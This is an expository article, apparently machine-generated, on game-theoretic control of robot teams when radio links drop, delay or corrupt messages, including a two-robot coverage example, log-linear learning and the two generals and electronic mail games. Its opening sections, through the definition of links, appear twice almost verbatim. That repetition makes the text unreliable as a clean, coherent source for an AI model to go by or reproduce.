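# Multi-Agent Control Games When Communication Fails

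## Control problems as games, and where messages enter

Multi-agent control is the branch of control engineering for groups of devices working on a shared task, such as robots searching a mine, vehicles sharing a road, or batteries and generators feeding one grid. Each device picks its own actions, but the result depends on what all of them do. An engineer can coordinate these choices by treating the devices as players in a game. The engineer gives each player an objective and a rule for pursuing it, choosing the objectives so that the group settles on a good joint action. To follow its rule, a player usually needs information about what the others are doing, which it often gets from messages. But radio links drop messages, deliver them late, and sometimes fail for minutes at a time.

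An agent is any device or program that chooses its own actions; the literature uses "agent" and "player" interchangeably. A single central computer could in principle choose for all the agents, but ten robots with five options each have nearly ten million joint actions, and each additional robot multiplies that number by five. Al-Husseini, Kochenderfer and Wray (2026), in *A Semi-Decentralized Approach to Multiagent Control*, note that central planners benefit from every agent's observations but scale poorly and are susceptible to communication failures. Paccagnan (2018), in *Distributed control and game design*, gives privacy as another reason to avoid central control. Central control may not even be possible in a power network, where households produce, store and consume electricity as they see fit. Shamma (2019), in *Game theory, learning, and control systems*, points out that no single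 actor in such a network has full information or full authority.

Moving decisions out to the agents does not remove the need for messages, but it means that agents can still act when communication fails, though on worse information.

How well the agents act then depends on decisions the designer made much earlier. *Are Multiagent Systems Resilient to Communication Failures?* (Brown, Borowski and Marden, 2017) divides the work into two phases. In the offline phase, the designer gives each agent decision rules before the details of the problem are known. In the online phase, the details appear and the agents follow their rules with no further input from the designer. In *Optimal Utility Design with Arbitrary Information Networks* (Singh, Wesley and Brown, 2025), the designer may know how many agents there will be, how a resource's value depends on the number of agents choosing it, and which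 agents can observe which others, but not what the resources are or which of them each agent can reach. Similarly, someone programming search robots for a mine might know that there will be six robots but have no map of the mine. If a link fails underground, nobody is there to rewrite the program, so it must already contain any sensible response.

The designer supplies two things offline. *Game-Theoretic Learning in Distributed Control* (Marden and Shamma, 2017) describes them as the agents' incentives, defined by utility functions, and the way agents react to one another's decisions, defined by a learning rule. Engineers can largely work on the two separately, choosing utilities that have good equilibria and then an existing learning rule that leads agents to them. This approach does not assume that the agents are selfish. Paccagnan states explicitly that they are programmable devices and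 that game theory is a toolbox for deriving algorithms, not a claim about how egoists behave.

Shamma writes a learning rule in a form that shows exactly where communication comes in:

$$a_i(t) \sim \mathrm{LR}\,[\,I_i(t);\; U_i\,]$$

Agent $i$ chooses its action at step $t$ using a rule LR, possibly randomized, whose inputs are the agent's utility function $U_i$ and the information $I_i(t)$ available to the agent up to that step. The designer fixes LR and $U_i$ offline. The network helps determine $I_i(t)$ online, and a link fault changes $I_i(t)$ in a way the designer may or may not have allowed for.

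### Two robots and three sites

A small game can define the remaining terms. Robot 1 can cover site X, worth 3, or site Y, worth 2. Robot 2 can cover site X or site Z, worth 1. A site counts once even if both robots cover it. The welfare $W$ is the system-level objective that the designer wants to maximize, which in this game is the total value of the covered sites. Paccagnan lists sensor deployment, facility location and vehicle scheduling among related practical problems. Large versions are NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every instance in time that grows only polynomially with its size, so designers settle for joint actions that are provably close to the best.

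A utility function is the local objective that the designer gives an agent to maximize. The simplest choice hands every agent $W$ itself. Another standard choice is the marginal contribution, the welfare with the agent taking part minus the welfare without it:

$$U_i(a) = W(a_i, a_{-i}) - W(\varnothing, a_{-i})$$

$a_{-i}$ stands for the actions of everyone except agent $i$, and $\varnothing$ means agent $i$ opts out. *The Cost of Denied Observation in Multiagent Submodular Optimization* (Grimsman, Seaton and colleagues, 2020) uses this version. Brown and colleagues instead subtract the welfare under an arbitrary baseline action. The choice of baseline does not affect behaviour, since it shifts the payoffs of all an agent's options by the same amount.

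| Robot 1 | Robot 2 | Welfare | Robot 1's utility | Robot 2's utility | Nash equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | X | 3 | 0 | 0 | no |
| X | Z | 4 | 3 | 1 | yes |
| Y | X | 5 | 2 | 3 | yes |
| Y | Z | 3 | 2 | 1 | no |

A best response is an action that maximizes an agent's utility given the others' actions. If robot 2 is on X, robot 1's best response is Y, which earns 2, while X would earn nothing. A Nash equilibrium is a joint action from which no agent gains by changing its action alone. With robot 1's site written first, the game's two Nash equilibria are (Y,X), with welfare 5, and (X,Z), with welfare 4. The robots can get stuck at (X,Z) because reaching (Y,X) requires both to move, and whichever moves first earns less.

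The price of anarchy measures how bad such traps can be. It is the worst equilibrium's welfare divided by the best possible welfare, so it lies between 0 and 1, and higher is better. For this game it is 4/5. Since the designer does not know the sites in advance, researchers usually report the worst case over a whole class of games, covering every set of resources and every set of available actions. This figure can be much lower than the ratio for a single game. If Y is worth just under 3 and Z just above 0, the same two equilibria remain, but the ratio drops to almost one half.

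The two-robot game is also a potential game, meaning that when one agent changes its action and the others keep theirs, the change in its utility equals the change in a common function called the potential. With marginal-contribution utilities, the potential is the welfare. For example, if robot 1 moves from Y to X while robot 2 stays on Z, its utility rises from 2 to 3 and the welfare rises from 3 to 4. The best joint action is therefore always an equilibrium. Agents that take turns making strict improvements must also stop at an equilibrium, because each move raises the welfare and there are only finitely many joint actions, but that equilibrium may not be the best one. From (X,X), the robots end at (Y,X) if robot 1 moves first and at (X,Z) if robot 2 does.

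Log-linear learning is a way out of the trap. At each step one agent, picked at random, reconsiders its action while the others repeat theirs. It chooses action $a_i$ with probability

$$\Pr[a_i] = \frac{e^{\beta U_i(a_i,\,a_{-i})}}{\sum_{a_i'} e^{\beta U_i(a_i',\,a_{-i})}}$$

where the sum runs over all the actions open to the agent. With $\beta = 0$ the choice is uniformly random, and as $\beta$ grows the agent picks its best response more and more reliably. Engineers often speak of the temperature, $1/\beta$: a hot system makes more worse-looking moves. At (X,Z) with $\beta = 1$, robot 1 abandons X for Y about 27 percent of the times its turn comes, and robot 2 is then free to take X. With $\beta = 3$ it does so about 5 percent of the time.

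Those occasional sacrifices help in the long run. *Finite-time convergence to an $\epsilon$-efficient Nash equilibrium in potential games* (Maddux, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2024) describes how, in a potential game, the long-run share of time that the system spends in a joint action $a$ becomes proportional to $e^{\beta\Phi(a)}$, where $\Phi$ is the potential. For the two robots, this gives (Y,X) about 61 percent of the time at $\beta = 1$ and about 95 percent at $\beta = 3$. However, the system takes longer to leave a trap when $\beta$ is larger. The number of rounds in the paper's general guarantee grows exponentially with the number of agents.

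To use the formula, an agent also needs to know the others' latest actions, because it has to evaluate every action it might take against them. For robot 1, this information is a single bit, whether robot 2 is on X, and the 0.8 figure and the 95 percent both assume that robot 1 receives it.

### When the bit does not arrive

A link is a one-way channel by which one agent learns another's action or state. The working links form the communication network, which researchers draw as a directed graph with an arrow for each link. The two-robot game has two possible arrows.

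With both removed, each robot needs some substitute for the missing information. Grimsman and colleagues use the simplest one: an agent treats any agent it cannot see as having opted out. Robot 1 compares 3 for X with 2 for Y, Robot 2 compares 3 with 1, and both go to X. The welfare is 3, or 60 percent of the best possible. This is below the price of anarchy guarantee of 0.8, which covers only equilibria, and (X,X) is not an equilibrium of the original game. Each robot computes a utility of 3 for itself, but its true marginal contribution is zero.

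Grimsman and colleagues call their substitute only one possibility, but the obvious alternative does no better in this game. If each robot assumes that the other has taken X, robot 1 goes to Y, robot 2 goes to Z, nobody covers the most valuable site, and the welfare is again 3. To reach 5 without messages, robot 1 would have to assume that X is taken and robot 2 that it is free. A designer who knew the three sites could build in these assumptions, but one working offline without a map has no obvious reason to favour robot 2.

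Most faults are less extreme than total silence. The simplest is a dropped message, where one report fails to arrive but the next may get through. Muralidharan, Yan and Mostofi (2014), in *Binary Log-Linear Learning with Stochastic Communication Links*, give two ways an agent can respond: ignore the missing agent, or assume that its last communicated action still stands. Suppose that the robots are at (Y,X), the best arrangement, that both play best responses, and that robot 1 misses a report. If robot 1 ignores robot 2, it moves to X. If robot 2 reconsiders next, it sees the collision and moves to Z. One lost packet has then moved the system permanently to (X,Z), the worse equilibrium. If robot 1 had kept robot 2's last known action, it would have stayed at Y and the arrangement would not have changed.

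Keeping the last known action has the same weakness as a delayed message, because both can leave a robot acting on outdated information. For example, suppose both robots start at X and robot 1 moves to Y. If robot 2 reconsiders before it learns of the move, it still assumes robot 1 is at X, so it moves to Z and leaves the most valuable site empty. With a prompt message, robot 2 would have stayed at X and the welfare would have been 5. The loss here is temporary, because one of the robots, determined by chance, will return to X once the messages catch up.

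The main difference between a lasting outage and a dropped message is that agents can no longer rely on waiting for the next packet. The last known action becomes less informative as it ages. *An Addendum to NeBula*, a 2025 description of one team's system for an underground robotics contest, gives a practical example of a rule for this case.

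## Control problems as games, and where messages enter

Multi-agent control is the branch of control engineering for groups of devices working on a shared task, such as robots searching a mine, vehicles sharing a road, or batteries and generators feeding one grid. Each device picks its own actions, but the result depends on what all of them do. An engineer can coordinate these choices by treating the devices as players in a game. The engineer gives every player an objective and a rule for pursuing it, and arranges the objectives so that the group settles on a good joint action. To follow its rule, a player usually needs information about what the others are doing, which often comes from messages. But radio links drop some messages, deliver others late, and sometimes deliver nothing for minutes.

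An agent is any device or program that chooses its own actions; the literature uses "agent" and "player" interchangeably. In principle, one central computer could choose for all the agents. But ten robots with five options each have nearly ten million joint actions, and each additional robot multiplies that number by five. Al-Husseini, Kochenderfer and Wray (2026), in *A Semi-Decentralized Approach to Multiagent Control*, note that central planners benefit from every agent's observations but scale poorly and are susceptible to communication failures. Paccagnan (2018), in *Distributed control and game design*, adds privacy as a reason to avoid central control. In a power network, central control may not be possible, because households make their own decisions about producing, storing and consuming electricity. Shamma (2019), in *Game theory, learning, and control systems*, points out that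 no single actor in such networks has full information or authority.

Moving decisions to the agents lets them keep acting when communication fails. They still need messages, because a failure leaves them with worse information.

How well they act then depends on decisions the designer made much earlier. *Are Multiagent Systems Resilient to Communication Failures?* (Brown, Borowski and Marden, 2017) divides the work into two phases. In the offline phase, the designer gives each agent decision rules before the details of the problem are specified. In the online phase, the details appear and the agents run their rules with no further input. In *Optimal Utility Design with Arbitrary Information Networks* (Singh, Wesley and Brown, 2025), the designer may know how many agents there will be, how a resource's value depends on the number of agents choosing it, and which agents can observe which others,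 but not what the resources are or which of them each agent can reach. Someone programming search robots might know that there will be six robots but have no map of the mine. If a link fails underground, nobody will be there to rewrite the program, so it must already include any sensible reaction.

In *Game-Theoretic Learning in Distributed Control*, Marden and Shamma (2017) divide the designer's offline work into utility functions, which define the agents' incentives, and a learning rule, which defines how agents react to one another's decisions. Engineers can largely work on the two separately, choosing utilities that have good resting points and then adopting an existing learning rule that leads agents to them. None of this assumes that the machines are selfish. Paccagnan explicitly treats the agents as programmable devices and game theory as a toolbox for deriving algorithms, with no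 claim about how selfish agents behave.

Shamma writes a learning rule in a form that shows exactly where communication comes in:

$$a_i(t) \sim \mathrm{LR}\,[\,I_i(t);\; U_i\,]$$

Agent $i$ chooses its action at step $t$ using a rule LR, which may involve randomness. The rule's inputs are the agent's utility function $U_i$ and the information $I_i(t)$ available to the agent up to that step. The designer fixes LR and $U_i$ offline, while the network helps determine $I_i(t)$ online. A link fault changes $I_i(t)$ in a way the designer may or may not have allowed for.

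### Two robots and three sites

A small example illustrates the remaining terms. Robot 1 can cover site X, worth 3, or site Y, worth 2. Robot 2 can cover site X or site Z, worth 1. A site's value counts once, however many robots cover it. The welfare $W$ is the system-level objective that the designer wants to maximize; here it is the total value of the covered sites. Paccagnan lists sensor deployment, facility location and vehicle scheduling among related practical problems. Large versions are NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every instance in a time that grows only polynomially with its size, so designers settle for joint actions that are provably close to the best.

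A utility function is the local objective that the designer gives an agent to maximize. The simplest choice hands every agent $W$ itself. Another standard choice is the marginal contribution, the welfare with the agent taking part minus the welfare without it:

$$U_i(a) = W(a_i, a_{-i}) - W(\varnothing, a_{-i})$$

Here $a_{-i}$ denotes the actions of every agent except $i$, and $\varnothing$ means that agent $i$ opts out. Grimsman, Seaton and colleagues (2020) use this version in *The Cost of Denied Observation in Multiagent Submodular Optimization*. Brown and colleagues instead subtract the welfare under an arbitrary baseline action. The choice of baseline does not affect behaviour, because it shifts the payoffs of all an agent's options by the same amount.

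| Robot 1 | Robot 2 | Welfare | Robot 1's utility | Robot 2's utility | Nash equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | X | 3 | 0 | 0 | no |
| X | Z | 4 | 3 | 1 | yes |
| Y | X | 5 | 2 | 3 | yes |
| Y | Z | 3 | 2 | 1 | no |

A best response is an action that maximizes an agent's utility given the others' actions. If robot 2 is on X, robot 1's best response is Y, which earns 2, while X would earn nothing. A Nash equilibrium is a joint action from which no agent gains by changing its action alone. With robot 1's site written first, the game's two equilibria are (Y,X), with welfare 5, and (X,Z), with welfare 4. The robots can get stuck at (X,Z) because reaching (Y,X) requires both to move, and whichever moves first lowers its own utility.

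The price of anarchy measures how bad such traps can be. It is the worst equilibrium's welfare divided by the best possible welfare, so it lies between 0 and 1, and higher is better. For this game it is 4/5. Since the designer does not know the sites in advance, researchers usually quote the figure for a whole class of games, taking the worst case over every set of resources and every set of available actions. That worst case can be much lower than 4/5. If Y were worth just under 3 and Z just above 0, the same two equilibria would remain, but the ratio would drop to almost one half.

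The two-robot game is also a potential game, meaning that any agent's gain from changing its action alone equals the change in one common function, the potential. With marginal-contribution utilities, the potential is the welfare. For example, if robot 1 moves from Y to X while robot 2 stays on Z, its utility rises from 2 to 3 and the welfare rises from 3 to 4. The best joint action is therefore always an equilibrium. If agents take turns making strict improvements, each move raises the welfare, and since there are finitely many joint actions, they eventually stop at an equilibrium, though it may not be the best one. From (X,X), the robots end at (Y,X) if robot 1 moves first and at (X,Z) if robot 2 does.

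Log-linear learning is a way out of the trap. At each step one agent, picked at random, reconsiders its action while the others repeat theirs. It chooses action $a_i$ with probability

$$\Pr[a_i] = \frac{e^{\beta U_i(a_i,\,a_{-i})}}{\sum_{a_i'} e^{\beta U_i(a_i',\,a_{-i})}}$$

where the sum runs over all the actions open to the agent. With $\beta = 0$ the choice is uniformly random, and as $\beta$ grows the agent picks its best response more and more reliably. Engineers often speak of the temperature, $1/\beta$: a hot system makes more moves that lower the mover's own utility. At (X,Z) with $\beta = 1$, robot 1 abandons X for Y about 27 percent of the times its turn comes, and robot 2 is then free to take X. With $\beta = 3$ it does so about 5 percent of the time.

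Those occasional sacrifices help in the long run. Maddux, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2024) explain in *Finite-time convergence to an $\epsilon$-efficient Nash equilibrium in potential games* that, in a potential game, the share of time the system spends in a joint action $a$ becomes proportional to $e^{\beta\Phi(a)}$, where $\Phi$ is the potential. The two robots therefore play (Y,X) about 61 percent of the time at $\beta = 1$ and about 95 percent at $\beta = 3$. However, the system takes longer to leave a trap when $\beta$ is larger. In the general guarantee that Maddux and colleagues prove, the number of rounds grows exponentially with the number of agents.

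The formula also requires information, because an agent using it has to evaluate every action it might take against the others' latest actions. Robot 1 needs only a single bit, whether robot 2 is on X, and both the 0.8 and the 95 percent depend on such bits arriving.

### When the bit does not arrive

A link is a one-way channel through which one agent learns another's action or state. The working links form the communication network, which researchers draw as a directed graph with an arrow for each link. The two-robot game has two possible arrows, one in each direction.

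If both are removed, each robot needs some substitute for the missing information. Grimsman and colleagues use a simple rule: an agent assumes that any agent it cannot see has opted out. Robot 1 compares 3 for X with 2 for Y and goes to X. Robot 2 compares 3 with 1 and also goes to X. The welfare is 3, or 60 percent of the best possible. This is below the price of anarchy of 0.8 because that guarantee covers only equilibria, and (X,X) is not an equilibrium of the original game. Each robot computes a utility of 3 for itself, although its true marginal contribution is zero.

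Grimsman and colleagues call their substitute only one possibility, but the obvious alternative does no better in this game. If each robot assumes that the other has taken X, robot 1 goes to Y and robot 2 goes to Z, leaving the most valuable site uncovered, and the welfare is again 3. To reach 5 without messages, robot 1 would have to assume that X is occupied and robot 2 that it is free. A designer who knew the three sites could build in these assumptions, but one working offline without a map has no obvious reason to favour robot 2.

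Most faults are less severe than total silence. The simplest is a dropped message, where one report fails to arrive but the next may get through. *Binary Log-Linear Learning with Stochastic Communication Links* (Muralidharan, Yan and Mostofi, 2014) describes two ways an agent can respond. It can ignore the missing agent, or it can assume that agent's last communicated action still stands. For example, suppose the robots are at (Y,X), the best arrangement, both play best responses, and robot 1 misses a report. If robot 1 ignores robot 2, it moves to X. If robot 2 reconsiders next, it finds X occupied and moves to Z, leaving the system at (X,Z) unless something else goes wrong. If robot 1 had instead relied on robot 2's last known action, it would have stayed at Y and the lost report would have done no harm.

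Relying on the last known action can also fail when messages are delayed, because that action may be out of date. Suppose the robots start at (X,X) and robot 1 moves to Y. If robot 2 reconsiders before the message about this move arrives, its record still has robot 1 at X, so it moves to Z and leaves the most valuable site empty. With a prompt message, robot 2 would have stayed at X and the welfare would have been 5. The loss in this example is temporary, because one of the robots will return to X once the delayed messages arrive, though which one is random.

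In a long outage, an agent can no longer just wait for the next packet, and the last known action becomes less reliable as time passes. One practical response is for the agent to move to where it can restore the link. *An Addendum to NeBula* (2025), which describes robots for underground exploration, gives one such rule: a robot out of range of its base station for more than 10 minutes retraces its steps until contact returns. This leaves less time for exploring, but the designers could write the rule offline without knowing the tunnels. The rule works only because the robot's movement affects the link. Al-Husseini and colleagues observe that the established models of costly, delayed, noisy and intermittent communication let messages influence actions but omit the effect of actions on later messages.

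Links can also fail in one direction only. If robot 1 hears nothing while robot 2 still hears robot 1, robot 1 goes to X, robot 2 responds with Z, and the welfare is 4. If the fault is reversed, robot 2 goes to X, robot 1 responds with Y, and the welfare is 5. Losing the link from robot 1 to robot 2 helps because it removes the worse equilibrium. But Brown and colleagues prove that in other games a single one-way loss can make the outcome arbitrarily bad. The example shows that counting failed links is of little use without knowing their directions. Field engineers therefore have reason to measure both directions, as *Multi-Robot Decentralized Collaborative SLAM in Planetary Analogue Environments* (2026) does. It reports delay and throughput each way for every pair of robots, with delays that varied during the mission and with distance.

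All the substitutes above depend on the agent noticing the fault, which it may not do. If robots report only when they change their action, a dropped report looks the same as no change. A message can also arrive corrupted. If robot 2 is on X but robot 1 receives "Z", robot 1 moves to X and has no reason to invoke any emergency rule.

*Distributed Learning over Noisy Communication Networks* (Akyol and Vasconcelos, 2026) quantifies the difference between links that erase a message with probability $\varepsilon$, which the receiver notices, and links that flip it with probability $p$, which the receiver does not. It studies games in which each agent has two actions and earns its payoff by matching its neighbours. When agents run log-linear learning and average over many uses of each link, the long-run distribution keeps its usual form, but the inverse temperature $\beta$ is multiplied by $1-\varepsilon$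 for erasures and by $1-2p$ for flips. Unreliable links therefore act like a higher temperature. A 10 percent flip rate has the same effect as a 20 percent erasure rate, because a flip removes a neighbour's vote for one action and also adds a vote for the other. For agents that act on a single noisy reading, the same multipliers hold only approximately, at high temperature.

### Losing an action and losing a measurement

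Everything so far concerns messages about what another agent has chosen. Control engineers also worry about losing measurements sent over a network inside a feedback loop. In such a loop, a sensor measures the physical state of a machine, a controller computes a correction, and a motor or valve applies it, many times a second.

The two losses call for different remedies. When robot 1 misses a reading of its own position, it can still predict where it is from its last position, its speed and a model of its wheels, but the prediction gets worse as the gap lengthens. The robot may drift off its route, and in a less stable machine the error may grow without limit. When robot 1 misses the message about robot 2's site, it can't predict the site from a law of motion, because the site is robot 2's decision and may depend on what robot 1 does. Even with a perfectly working feedback loop, robot 1 can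 then drive to a site that robot 2 has already covered, which leaves the welfare at 3.

In real systems the same packet may matter in both ways, since a robot's position can be a measurement in one calculation and an action in another. *Bringing Network Coding into Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) tests delay and packet loss on two separate tasks, robots estimating their positions together and a vehicle deciding whether to overtake at high speed. A late packet still has some use for estimating positions, and the experiments include a method that accounts for the delay and re-estimates, as well as a naive one that treats each packet as current on arrival. A decision to overtake is less able to wait. This difference affects the choice of network protocol. Protocols that guarantee delivery resend or decode packets, and the receiver may have to wait for earlier packets before it can use later ones.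 Messages then arrive late instead of being lost, which suits position estimation but may not suit overtaking.

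## What standard formulations assume about links

Writing an agent's utility as $U_i(a_i, a_{-i})$ presumes that the agent has access to $a_{-i}$, the actions of all other agents. Brown and colleagues point out that many common formulations make this assumption only implicitly. The formulations differ in what information an agent must receive, who must send it, and how recent it must be.

| Formulation | What an agent must receive | From whom | How fresh |
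|---|---|---|---|
| Best response, log-linear learning | Current action | Every agent that affects its utility | Up to date whenever it reconsiders |
| Fictitious play | All past actions, or a running count | Every agent that affects its utility | Complete; a late report does little harm |
| Payoff-based learning | The payoff of the action it just played | A source that the theory leaves open | Before its next choice |
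| Feedback solution of a dynamic game | Full state of the system | Every agent | At every step, or continuously |
| Graphical game | Neighbours' states | Its neighbours in the graph | At all times |
| Joint policy for a Markov game | Joint state and an agreed joint action | Every teammate | At every step |

### Learning rules

In best-response and log-linear learning, an agent needs the others' current actions only when it reconsiders its own. These rules are also typically uncoupled, meaning that no agent knows another's utility function. So if a report from robot 2 goes missing, robot 1 can't work out where robot 2 would have gone.

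In fictitious play, an agent counts how often each other agent has chosen each action, and best-responds as if those frequencies will continue. In the earlier two-robot game, site X is worth 3, Y is worth 2 and Z is worth 1. If robot 2 has spent a fraction $q$ of past rounds at X, robot 1 expects $3(1-q)$ from X and 2 from Y, so it picks X whenever $q$ is below one third. After 100 rounds, one missing report shifts robot 1's estimate of $q$ by at most about one percentage point. Random losses do little harm, but losses that depend on the action can bias the count. If rock blocks the radio at X, robot 1 never hears from robot 2 while robot 2 is there, so it goes on treating X as free.

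Payoff-based learning can still depend on information about other agents, even though each agent observes only the payoff of its own action and favours actions that have had high payoffs. Brown and colleagues object that an "unspecified oracle" supplies these payoffs. Robot 1's marginal contribution at X is 3 if robot 2 is elsewhere and 0 if robot 2 is also there. A sensor that only confirms that robot 1 is covering X gives the same reading in both cases, so computing the payoff still requires knowing whether robot 2 is at X. In some systems, an agent can measure its payoff directly. A driver can time a journey with a clock in the car, and the journey time already includes the effect of everyone else's choice of road.

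### Dynamic games and joint policies

In a dynamic game, agents act repeatedly, and their actions change a physical state, such as positions and speeds. The continuous-time version is a differential game. *Cost Inference for Feedback Dynamic Games from Noisy Partial State Observations* (2023) gives the usual definition of a feedback strategy, in which each player observes the state $x_t$ at each time $t$ and applies $u_t^i = \gamma_t^i(x_t)$. In a feedback Nash equilibrium, the strategies must also remain an equilibrium from any state at any later stage. The agents can then recover from unexpected changes, provided each agent sees the resulting state.

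An agent may need the full state even when its objective mentions only its neighbours. Mylvaganam and Piet-Lahanier (2020), in *Robust consensus-seeking via a multi-player nonzero-sum differential game*, study agents that try to bring their states together. Each agent's cost contains its own control effort and the gap between its state and its neighbours' average. The equilibrium control is nevertheless

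$$u_i^*(t) = -B_i^{\top} P_i(t)\, X(t)$$

where $X$ is the global state, $B_i$ describes how agent $i$'s input moves the system, and $P_i$ comes from a set of coupled equations that the designer solves in advance. Agent 1 cares about agent 2, but agent 2's next move depends on agent 3, so agent 1's best control generally depends on agent 3 as well.

Graphical games in control need fewer links because each agent's strategy uses only its own state and its neighbours' states. On a ring of ten agents, this cuts the number of one-way links from 90 to 20. The remaining links are no more reliable, and the standard formulation still assumes that they always work. In work on partial-decision information, agents also estimate the actions they cannot observe directly, but they exchange these estimates over links too.

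To follow a joint policy for a Markov game, the usual model for a team planning under uncertainty, agents must agree at every step on both the current state and the joint action. In the normal procedure, as described in *Planning Not to Talk* (Karabag, Neary and Topcu, 2022), the agents share their local states and then together draw one joint action from the policy. The shared draw matters as much as the shared state. Suppose the policy picks (Y,X) or (X,Z) with equal probability, for an average welfare of 4.5. If each agent draws separately, the result is (X,X) or (Y,Z) half the time, and the average drops to 3.75. Karabag and colleagues note that multiagent planning and learning algorithms typically offer no guarantee against losses of communication.

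Some recent work drops the assumption of a shared state, which theorists were slow to do because it can make games much harder to solve. Linear-quadratic games, which have linear dynamics and quadratic costs, are the best understood dynamic games. *Best Response Strategies for Asymmetric Sensing in Linear-Quadratic Differential Games* (2024) notes that even two-player versions with well-known solutions may become intractable when strategies include sensing and communication, because what a player knows then depends on earlier actions. The paper makes progress by limiting one player's sensing while the other keeps playing its security strategy, the one with the best worst-case result.

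Two other papers compute equilibria under narrower conditions. In *Noncooperative Game in Multi-controller System under Delayed and Asymmetric Information* (2026), the players have different, delayed information, and the equilibrium is unique if they use only linear strategies. One player's control then includes a correction proportional to the difference between the two players' estimates of the state, so that player has to reconstruct the other's estimate. In *Communication and Control Co-design in Non-cooperative Games* (2025), each player is penalized for every message that carries the state to its remote controller. The controllers ignore what they could learn from not receiving a message, for example that little has changed if a sensor transmits only after a large change.

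The full-state solution may not be the best one when information is poor. *Approximate Feedback Nash Equilibria with Sparse Inter-Agent Dependencies* (2024) penalizes strategies for depending on many other agents, so each agent ignores some of them. In simulations with noisy observations of the other agents, these strategies reduced the interacting agents' costs by up to 77 percent compared with the standard equilibrium. The result supports using fewer links, but it doesn't measure what happens when a link fails, because the noise corrupted readings without removing them.

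### What "robust" usually covers

Robust games usually deal with uncertainty about payoffs, not link failures. Each player knows a range for its payoffs, with no probabilities attached, and chooses the action with the best worst case given the other players' strategies. Suppose robot 1 knows only that X is worth between 2.5 and 3.5. If robot 2 is elsewhere, X is worth at least 2.5 and beats Y. If robot 2 is on X, robot 1 should go to Y. Robot 1 has accounted for its uncertainty about X's value, but it still needs the same bit telling it whether robot 2 is on X. It could treat the missing bit as another uncertainty about its payoff, which amounts to choosing a proxy payoff, but the equilibrium analysis would no longer apply without changes.

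H-infinity control has a different target, which is outside disturbances such as gusts of wind. Its designers limit how much a disturbance can be amplified into error, and they can treat the problem as a game in which the disturbance is the opponent. Mylvaganam and Piet-Lahanier add such an opponent to their $N$ agents. Starting from zero error, their controls guarantee

$$\int_0^T \Big( \|Z\|^2 + \sum_{i=1}^{N} \|u_i\|^2 \Big)\, dt \;\le\; \gamma^2 \int_0^T \|\omega\|^2\, dt$$

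where $\|Z\|^2$ is the sum of the agents' squared errors, $\omega$ is the disturbance and $\gamma$ sets the permitted amplification. This holds for any disturbance of finite energy, but only if every agent applies its control to the true $X$.

Treating a stale reading of $X$ as another disturbance requires further work. The resulting error enters through the agent's own motors, whereas the theorem covers a disturbance that enters elsewhere. The size of the error also depends on how far the state has moved since the last good reading, so the designer does not know an upper limit for the right-hand side of the inequality in advance.

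### The case for assuming good links

Assuming that all links work lets a designer combine a price of anarchy bound with a theorem that a learning rule converges to equilibrium, because both results concern the same game. When a link fails, an agent maximizes some substitute for its utility, and the group is then playing a game that nobody has analysed. Six robots have 30 possible one-way links and therefore more than a billion possible networks, and without the assumption the designer would have to redo the analysis for each one.

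Agents may also not need messages if they can observe each other directly, which Brown and colleagues mention as the alternative to communication. A robot with a camera can often see which site its neighbour occupies, though not where the neighbour has decided to go. Direct observation is a reasonable defence for vehicles on an open road, but a weaker one in a mine, where the walls that block radio also block the view.

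Mylvaganam and Piet-Lahanier offer a more modest justification. They leave distributed control aside and suggest that performance without communication constraints can serve as a benchmark for methods that face them. The assumption seems unobjectionable for that purpose, but it becomes a problem when someone uses the benchmark to predict how robots will perform on a real radio network.

### Why confirmations don't settle the matter

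An obvious fix is to have every receiver send an acknowledgement, a message confirming that a packet arrived. The sender can then resend the packet until it receives an acknowledgement. This works well for passing on a fact, as long as some packets get through. In a feedback loop, a controller can also learn from acknowledgements which of its commands reached the motor, and this changes which design is best. But acknowledgements can't make two agents certain that they will act together.

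The two robots face this problem when they are at (X,Z), with welfare 4, and want to move to (Y,X), with welfare 5. If only one moves, the welfare is 3. Computer scientists call the general version the coordinated attack problem, or the two generals problem. Two generals on opposite sides of an enemy win if they attack together and lose if one attacks alone, and they can communicate only through messengers who may not arrive. *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* (2020) credits Jim Gray with the well-known 1978 description, and adds that the problem had appeared earlier under another name.

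No protocol can guarantee agreement unless the outcome is fixed in advance. Suppose that under some protocol no general ever attacks alone, and take the successful run with the fewest delivered messages. The sender of the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. The receiver must therefore attack even if it didn't arrive, since otherwise the sender could end up alone. So the attack would have succeeded with one message fewer, which contradicts the choice of run. This contradiction doesn't arise only if the run has no delivered messages, in which case the generals attack whatever they hear.

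In 1990, Joseph Halpern and Yoram Moses explained the result in terms of knowledge. A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. *A computer scientist looks at game theory* restates their argument. When the generals attack, the attack must be common knowledge, but when messages can go missing, the arrival of a message never becomes common knowledge, however many are delivered. Once the first message arrives, general 2 knows the plan. Once the acknowledgement arrives, general 1 knows that general 2 knows it. Each further delivery adds only one of the infinitely many levels that common knowledge requires.

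The impossibility depends on which losses can occur. *Back to the Coordinated Attack Problem* (2021) examines which patterns of loss leave the problem solvable. The problem remains unsolvable even if the channel can't lose all messages forever. But it is solvable if the designer knows that the channel never loses more than two messages in a row, because robot 1 can send three copies and both robots can swap in the fourth round.

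### The electronic mail game

The generals' problem requires certainty, which engineers rarely insist on. Rubinstein (1989), in *The Electronic Mail Game*, showed that even a small probability of message loss can prevent coordination when each player only maximizes its expected payoff. Two players face one of two coordination games, and only the first player learns which. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof*, the first game has probability 0.51 and action A is safe. Action B pays each player 2 if the second game is on and both choose B, but a player who chooses B alone loses 4. If the second game is on, the first player's computer sends a message, the other computer confirms it, the first confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message is lost. Each message is lost independently with probability $\varepsilon$.

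Consider a player whose computer has sent a message and received nothing back. Either the message never arrived, with probability $\varepsilon$, or it arrived and the reply disappeared, with probability $(1-\varepsilon)\varepsilon$. Given the silence, the probability that the player's own message failed is

$$z = \frac{\varepsilon}{\varepsilon + (1-\varepsilon)\varepsilon} = \frac{1}{2-\varepsilon} > \frac{1}{2}$$

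A better channel makes silence rarer at any step, but it hardly changes what an agent can infer from silence. $z$ is about 0.526 with a 10 percent loss rate and about 0.503 with a 1 percent loss rate.

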